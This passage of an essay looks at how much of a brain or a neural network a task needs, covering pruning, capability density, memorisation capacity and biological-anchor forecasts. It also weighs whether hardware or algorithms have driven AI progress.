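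Han and colleagues suggest that networks develop this division of labour because it keeps different computations from interfering with one another. An artificial network uses no extra energy to keep a neuron active, so saving energy can't explain the division, though it could in a brain.

These results are about the necessary share. A task that fails without 0.1 percent of the neurons may also depend on most of the other 99.9 percent. To find the sufficient share, researchers have to remove as many neurons as they can without making the task fail.

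### Cutting a network down

Removing parameters permanently is called pruning. Engineers do it to make models cheaper to run. They usually start with the parameters closest to zero or with entire layers that seem to have little effect.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from some open models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. A little further training repaired some of the damage. But a multiple-choice test can miss a loss that would be obvious in a long piece of writing or a calculation with many steps.

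Shrinking a language model seems to impair its memory for facts early. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that removing more than 30 percent of a model's parameters clearly impaired its recall of facts from training, while removing 60 to 70 percent left it largely able to use information supplied in the prompt. They found the same pattern when they trained smaller models from the start. If this holds generally, a model that gets its facts from the prompt could be much smaller than one that has to recall them from training.

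Pruning also weakens a model more than the reduction in its size suggests. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with smaller versions that developers had made by pruning or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The smaller versions usually achieved less per parameter than the originals. For example, if engineers cut a typical model from 10 billion parameters to 5 billion and it then performs like a typical model with 4 billion, it has lost 60 percent of its effective size but only half of its parameters. Many of the removed parameters must therefore have been useful.

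### Why learning may need a larger network

A network that still works after heavy pruning may have needed the removed parameters while it was learning. Frankle and Carbin tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) with small networks that classify pictures. They trained a network, removed the parameters closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the smaller network. Networks with less than 10 to 20 percent of the original parameters learned as well as the full network.

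So a small network could learn the task, but only with the right starting values. The same small networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when the researchers gave them new random values. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large network contains many smaller ones, a few of which start with values that make learning easy. A bigger network is more likely to include one of these, just as having more lottery tickets makes a person more likely to win.

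The method did not work unchanged on larger networks. Frankle and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could find good small networks inside these only if they reset the parameters to values from shortly after training began. The full network therefore had to do some of the learning first. In either case, researchers had to train the full network to find out which parameters to keep, so the method alone doesn't save the computation needed to train a large network.

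A child learning to read may likewise need more brain tissue than a fluent adult, so what is enough for the adult could be too little for a machine that has to learn.

But a network doesn't always have to start out large. With better training text and methods, small models now reach scores that only large ones could reach a few years ago. Larger models often help by writing or selecting some of that text.

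### Smaller models with the same scores

Xiao and colleagues measured this progress with a quantity they call capability density. They first trained a series of reference models of different sizes and worked out how test scores rise with size. A model's density is then

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion on tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched or beat one with 7 billion from September 2023.

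The published version covers 51 models. Density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year.

The exact rate is doubtful for two reasons. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with no more than 828 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to judge models with tens of billions. Their formula also assumes that the reference model learns from a trillion tokens. A small model that learns from ten times as much text can therefore count as denser simply because its developers used more compute to train it, which reduced the compute needed to run it.

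The trend also can't continue for long. Five more years at the same rate would shrink a model with 70 billion parameters to one with about 480,000. At 3.6 bits each, the highest estimate of what a parameter can store, those could hold only about 1.7 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that an English speaker's knowledge of the language alone takes seven times as many.

Small models still know fewer facts than large ones. Li tested this with questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Across models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Letting a model reason before it answered added only about 2 points, and nothing on the most obscure questions.

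Newer models did not recall rare facts noticeably better than older ones of the same size. If recall had improved as fast as the density trend implies, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Li measured a rise of 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from no change. He revised his scoring after outside critics found it didn't match his description, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates for individual models.

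Li goes too far in presenting this as a refutation of the density trend, because both results can be right. Xiao and colleagues used tests on which better methods can help, while Li deliberately used questions on which they can't. Small models have become much better at reasoning, programming and commonly taught knowledge, while their capacity for rare facts has hardly changed.

### How many bits can a parameter store?

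Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on random data. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one only by memorising it. If the model predicts the next word of ordinary text correctly, it may have learned a pattern rather than memorised the sentence. The amount the model has stored is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the random sequences with the model than without it.

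For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on data sets of increasing size. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached capacity, then began to memorise less and generalise more.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and six sizes of one design, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of new parameters that developers add to a finished model, and found 2 bits per parameter in one case. Training was short, however, and the method ignored sequences that the adapter had only partly learned, so the true capacity may be higher. Li cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for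 made-up facts. Capacity evidently depends on the network's design, the kind of data and the length of training, so a range of 0.8 to 3.6 bits is safer than any single figure.

Within this range, a network needs between 280 million and 1.25 billion parameters to store 10<sup>9</sup> bits, the amount that Turing allowed for his thinking machine and that Landauer's experiments suggest a person remembers. The Meta model that passed the Turing test has 405 billion parameters and could store between 300 and 1,500 times as much.

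But storing random sequences is easier in one respect than knowing facts, because the model only has to repeat each sequence as it learned it. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use this to answer a question about French trains, and a network may need more parameters to make a fact available in many contexts.

### A small model that looks things up

If facts take up most of a large model, perhaps a much smaller one could do the reasoning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to reason and solve problems but gives up most of its memorised knowledge. It would look up facts when it needed them, as a person would.

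A core with a billion parameters would take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is small enough for a phone, and could store roughly as many bits as a person remembers. It would be about a thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4, measured in parameters. The facts could be stored separately on an ordinary disk, which is far cheaper than the fast memory that a network needs for its parameters.

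The pruning experiments offer some support for this, since the models lost facts well before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. The rapid improvement of small models on reasoning tests is also consistent with it. Li's analysis assumes that a model's parameters divide into separate shares for facts, skills such as reasoning, and language.

That division is an assumption, though, which his data don't test. They show that rare facts take up space, which would be true even if the same parameters were also used for reasoning. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning, but their 46 tasks did not include recall of facts.

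The line between knowledge and reasoning is also unclear. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that nearly all the information in a language is in the meanings of words, so a core has to store a lot of knowledge just to understand questions. A doctor who recognises a rare disease from three symptoms is using remembered facts, and would not know what to look up without them.

A core could probably do without the founding dates of museums, but it would need enough knowledge to recognize which facts are relevant to a problem. Nobody has measured how many parameters that takes. The tests on which small models do well don't settle the question, because their questions usually contain most of the information needed to answer them or require knowledge that appears in many textbooks. A better test would be a long research problem in an unfamiliar field, with access to a good library but no hints about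 what to look up.

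## If a small part is enough, is software the bottleneck?

If each task needs only a small part of the brain, today's chips are probably fast enough to run a human-level program for any one of them. But developers also need computing power to train a program and to find out how to train it, so software is not the only bottleneck. By two estimates, better methods account for a little less than half of past progress in AI. The most valuable methods also seem to have helped mainly developers with a lot of hardware.

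### From a share of the brain to a number of chips

The argument for a software bottleneck rests on a short calculation:

running compute = share of the brain required × computing power of the whole brain / efficiency of the program

A program has an efficiency of 1 if it needs as much computing as the estimate allows for the same piece of brain. If it needs a tenth as much, its efficiency is 10. The table uses Open Philanthropy's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Its unit is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, which does up to about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Nvidia's newer chips are faster.

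| Share of the brain | Program with efficiency 1 | Program with efficiency 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, 1 chip | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 100 chips |
| 0.1 | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, a tenth of a chip | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, 10 chips |
| 0.01 | 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of a chip | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, 1 chip |

With an efficient program, one chip is enough for the whole brain, so the argument about parts of the brain is unnecessary. That argument matters more if the whole brain needs more computation. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, an equally efficient program would need 100 chips for the whole brain but only one for 1 percent of it.

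We can't use a working program to separate the share of the brain a task uses from the program's efficiency relative to the brain. By Moravec's estimate for the brain, Stockfish's 68 MIPS could mean that Kasparov used his whole brain and the program is 1.5 million times as efficient at chess, or that he used 1 percent of it and the program is 15,000 times as efficient.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was more optimistic about hardware than most, insisting that the processing power of the time was adequate for AI. J. Storrs Hall reported this view in a 2007 book and quoted the passage in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute. Hall translated it into 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, the speed of a top-end personal computer in 2007, compared with 10<sup>13.5</sup> for Moravec's view and 10<sup>16</sup> for Kurzweil's. If the whole brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 10<sup>11</sup>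 would be enough for a task that takes 1 percent of the brain and a program 100 times as efficient as the brain.

By 2009 a hobbyist could afford a machine at Moravec's level, about a decade sooner than Hall had predicted, because graphics chips had improved quickly. Nobody built a human-level AI with one. This failure fits Minsky's view that the program was missing, but also the views that 10<sup>13.5</sup> was too low or that a hobbyist's machine could run such a program but not train it.

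### How many years is a hundredfold reduction worth?

Many forecasters predict when affordable computers will match the brain. If a task needs only 1 percent of the brain, that date moves forward by the time it takes affordable computing to grow a hundredfold:

years saved = log(100) / log(growth per year)

| Growth of affordable computing | Years saved |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every 10 to 16 years | 20 to 32 |
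| Double every two years | 13 |
| Tenfold every four years | 8 |
| Fivefold every year | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives both tenfold rates, the slower one for recent hardware prices and the faster one for the longer term. They suit a forecast about running a program on a fixed budget. The fivefold rate is closer to what has happened with training, because companies have also spent more each year.

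AI Impacts estimated that the brain does 1 to 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. It asked when hardware that powerful would cost no more than a person, at $100 an hour for three years. The simplest version of its calculation gave a date between 2003 and 2058. If only 1 percent of the brain is necessary, the latest date moves to about 2027.

Using more realistic distributions, AI Impacts estimated a 30 percent chance that such hardware already existed. It treated this as some evidence that hardware is not much more important than software, since human-level AI did not yet exist. If a task needs a smaller share of the brain, that evidence is stronger, because fast enough hardware would have existed for longer.

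The assumed budget can matter as much as the share of the brain. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, pointed out that forecasters often ask when a human-level machine will cost $1,000, although somebody would certainly build one for $1 million. She estimated that the two budgets give dates about fifteen years apart.

Needing only a small part of the brain helps little if software takes longer than hardware, as an early forecast shows. The computer scientist David Waltz published it in the 1988 *Artificial Intelligence* issue of *Daedalus*, which also contained Hillis's essay. At the time, $20 million would buy five Connection Machines, with about one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If speed rose a thousandfold per decade, the same money would buy enough to match the brain's processing power by 2012. Memory would take until 2017, because Waltz assumed that the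 brain stores 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, over 600 times the upper bound from synapses described earlier. At his rate of a tenfold increase every five years, needing only 1 percent of that memory would have moved the date to 2007.

But Waltz thought the hardware might be the easiest part, so cheaper hardware in 2007 would not have solved the other problems. He expected the software to take until well beyond 2017. After that, the machine might need twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment.

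The computer scientist Richard Sutton expected a shorter wait. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) reports that he saw a 50% chance of the software arriving within a decade of sufficient hardware.

### One task and every task

Doing one task at a time reduces the computing speed a machine needs, but not the storage. If a hundred tasks each used a different 1 percent of the brain, a machine doing them one at a time would need 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of what an H100 can do. But at one byte for each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the hundred programs would take up 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 1,250 H100s to hold all the programs and 13 to hold the program for a single task.

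A byte per synapse may be far too much, since people seem to remember only about 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Tasks also overlap. Reading aloud and following a conversation both require a knowledge of words, which a machine could store once. But people often do several things at the same time. A cook who talks to a friend while chopping onions is using vision, movement and language together, and a machine doing the same would need enough speed for all three.

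The extra memory is also less of a burden for a company that serves many people. One user may want a translation while another wants a proof, so a mixture-of-experts model that handles thousands of requests together will use most of its experts and leave little of the memory idle.

Moravec thought that even abstract tasks depend on more of the brain than researchers had assumed. The economist Robin Hanson questioned his argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Chess does not support his view, because a computer can play it well without human intuition. He is more likely to be right about a task such as planning a wedding, which draws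 on much of what a person knows about other people.

### Learning for thirty years

Running a program is cheap compared with training one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when someone would be able to train an AI that transforms the world. She based it on several *biological anchors*, each of which used a fact about living things to guess how much computation the training would take. Her *lifetime anchor* starts from the computation that a human brain does between birth and the age of about thirty. Thirty years is roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the total is

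10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

In his 2021 post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes reports that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and that DeepMind had already used about 10<sup>23</sup> to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra assumed that computers would probably learn less efficiently than brains do, so she multiplied the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, which gives 10<sup>27</sup>. She still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a rich company could already have trained such an AI, and none had.

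Developers have since passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train the 405-billion-parameter model that later passed the Turing test. That is 38 times the computation a brain does in thirty years. If language takes a tenth of the brain, the training used 380 times the computation the language part does in that time.

The model can't do everything that a thirty-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods that Meta used. If the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is about right, the brain shows that a better method is possible, and the missing part is software. But a developer who doesn't know that method has to use more computation instead (Cotra's guess was 1,000 times as much), and then hardware is the limit.

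Part of the difference is how much language each learner takes in. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would hear about 1.6 billion words in thirty years. Meta's model learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because people also learn by seeing and touching, and start with brains that evolution has already shaped.

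Byrnes objected that Cotra's factor counts the same inefficiency twice. Simulating a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on the hardware he considered would use about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a real brain. The FLOP/s estimate therefore already includes the inefficiency of doing the brain's work on a computer.

Byrnes's objection applies to a program that uses the brain's own learning method. He assumed for the sake of argument that researchers will discover this method, that it differs fundamentally from today's networks, and that people can understand it. On those assumptions, he put the chance that training would cost less than $10 million at more than 25 percent. Cotra was asking about methods closer to existing ones, and a penalty makes sense for those.

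The evidence for the size of her penalty was weak, though. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who puts her estimate at a factor of about 300. She based the estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever learning methods researchers had at the time.

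### Does progress follow computing power?

Moravec claimed in 1998 that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' computers. AI researchers in 1960 had machines that ran at about 1 MIPS, and typical AI workstations in 1990 were no faster, which he thought explained thirty years of slow progress. Hall agreed that slow computers had held the field back, and added that they had also led researchers to prefer the wrong kinds of program, because researchers chose methods that ran quickly before anyone knew which methods would work.

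Hanson raised two objections. First, if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Second, Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and there is no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve those problems.

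Moravec answered the first point with a simple model. In it, a thousand researchers each have a computer that runs at 100 MIPS, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and a given budget buys twice as much computing power each year. The computers become fast enough in year 20. If the government keeps only ten researchers and gives each a computer 100 times as powerful, they are fast enough in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck.

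In this model, a task that needs only 1 percent of the brain has the same effect as a computer that is a hundred times faster. The hardware is ready in year 14, when all thousand researchers are still at work. Whether they succeed depends on how many experiments they need and how many they can do in 14 years, but the model includes neither number. Hanson said that Moravec needed an equation for how the rate of successful experiments depends on both the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

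Moravec conceded that other limits would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computing power. He never really answered Hanson's second point, which was a good one. Examples from fields that researchers already regarded as limited by hardware can't show that hardware determines the pace of progress in every field.

Hardware and software can also partly replace each other. In Grace's example from the board game Go, the program MoGo could reach the same rating with 64 simulated games as the weaker FatMan could with 1,024. Each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing, so the difference in total computing was probably less than 16-fold. Grace suggested picturing human-level AI as a curve of many combinations of hardware and software. If the curve is steep, even crude programs become good enough at about the same level of hardware as better ones, and a forecast based on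 the brain's computing power works well. If it is flat, the quality of the program decides almost everything. She knew of such data only for chess and Go, and she knew of no strong evidence about which shape applies to intelligence in general.

### Is a better learning method waiting to be found?

People who believe that software is the bottleneck often call the situation a hardware overhang. The pseudonymous blogger lsusr described it in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, partly in response to Byrnes's post. Lsusr predicted that networks like GPT would never match people at everything, however much data they learned from, because the brain uses a radically different method that learns much more from each example. Lsusr expected this method to fit in a handful of scientific papers. Within ten years of their publication, it would be running on computers at scale, and within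 another ten, a start-up could afford to train an AI more capable than any living person.

Readers complained that the title was confusing, since "overhang" normally refers to whichever of hardware and algorithms is ahead, and lsusr agreed that hardware was ahead. One reader argued that hardware was behind. A computer may have about as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but each neuron has at least a thousand synapses, and the reader guessed that each transistor has about ten connections. This comparison leaves out speed. A transistor can switch a billion times per second, while neurons fire at most once per second on average.

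Lsusr offered no direct evidence and put the probability at "at least 10%". The best reason to take the idea seriously is that people need so little language to learn to speak. That reason would be weaker if the brain's method were too complicated for anyone to write down. A reply to the sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, argues that engineers might still find a simple method, since deep learning and evolution are both fairly simple.

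### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast can be used to partly test this, because it predicted computing power and methods separately. The 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, examines why that now looks too late. It relies on a report card by John Crox, who checked both the forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI.

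Cotra and Davidson were close to right about how much companies would spend on chips and how quickly chips would get cheaper. Their main error was expecting better methods to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, when the true figure was about 3. Better methods and more computation together increased effective computing power for training 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. When Crox recalculated Davidson's forecast with the new numbers, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

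Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had done very little research on the question. The post suggests that classifying images was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

This error matters more than a mistake about the share of the brain. Over five years, growth of 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold compounds to a difference of about 230-fold. The post also reports that the forecast barely changes with only the most plausible anchor, the one based on the human brain and tasks that last hours to days. The anchors span so many factors of ten that moving one of them by a factor of 100 matters less than getting the growth rate right.

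The evidence is mixed on whether software was the bottleneck. Methods improved much faster than Cotra expected, and that made a great difference, but the improvements worked like extra computation. The post finds that no new paradigm has replaced the approach of 2020, and that larger training runs have continued to produce predictably better models. This doesn't refute lsusr, since an undiscovered better method could exist, but it does show that developers made a lot of progress without one.

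### How much came from computing and how much from methods?

By Crox's numbers, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year. Computation grew 3.6-fold, and better methods contributed a further factor of 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for roughly 54 percent of the growth and methods for 46 percent.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models to estimate progress over a longer period. They found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. The computation used in training runs grew by a factor of about ten million in the same period. By that estimate, better methods account for 38 percent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

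Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which methods produced the gain. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Compared with an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, all the improvements they tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for three other improvements raised the total to about 76, still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

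Repeating the comparison at several sizes showed that one improvement, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, became more valuable as models grew. The Transformer replaced the LSTM after 2017 and is the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues to training runs of the size common in 2023, the change of design alone would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352.

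Developers have also learned to divide computation better between larger networks and more training text. This reduces the computation needed by another factor of 3.7 at that size, and by much less in small runs. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360. The two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

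They extrapolated a long way, from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. They did not test the effect of the choice of training text, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that match older ones with less computation, but had too few suitable models to check whether progress depends on size.

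If Gundlach and colleagues are right, we can't fully separate hardware from software, because the value of better software depends on how much computation is available. A researcher limited to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20 from a decade of better methods, less than the 32 that they attribute to Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. With a million times as much computation, the gain from the same methods is a factor in the thousands.

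The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year when each is compared with an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their advantage stays at about twofold, so the same series shows no progress in methods.

Small developers have still gained a good deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. GPT-2 was tiny by 2026 standards, but at over a billion parameters it was much larger than any model in Gundlach's experiments.

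### Finding a method also takes computing

Improving a program requires testing ideas, and each test may involve training a network. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing 36 improvements used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the improvements could have been developed with no more than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow the search for better methods dramatically. But for improvements that took significant resources, the amount of computing required has doubled every year.

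Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain to two changes, so half of the improvements need not provide half of the benefit. They also warn that a method that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with few chips could discard it. The Transformer is a partial counterexample. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 after training it on one machine with eight graphics chips, and it already worked well enough to attract attention. Its full value became clear only when others trained much larger versions.

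Cunningham and colleagues have developed something like the equation Hanson asked for in 1998. In their model, how fast methods improve depends on human researchers, the abilities of existing AI systems, and the computing power available for experiments. If experiments and ideas are strong complements, so that neither is much use without the other, a shortage of chips limits progress however good the ideas are.

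They also calculated that for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, each one-point rise on an index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. Better software therefore does not yet seem able to sustain an acceleration without more hardware, but they think the gain per point has been growing and may soon pass 15 percent.
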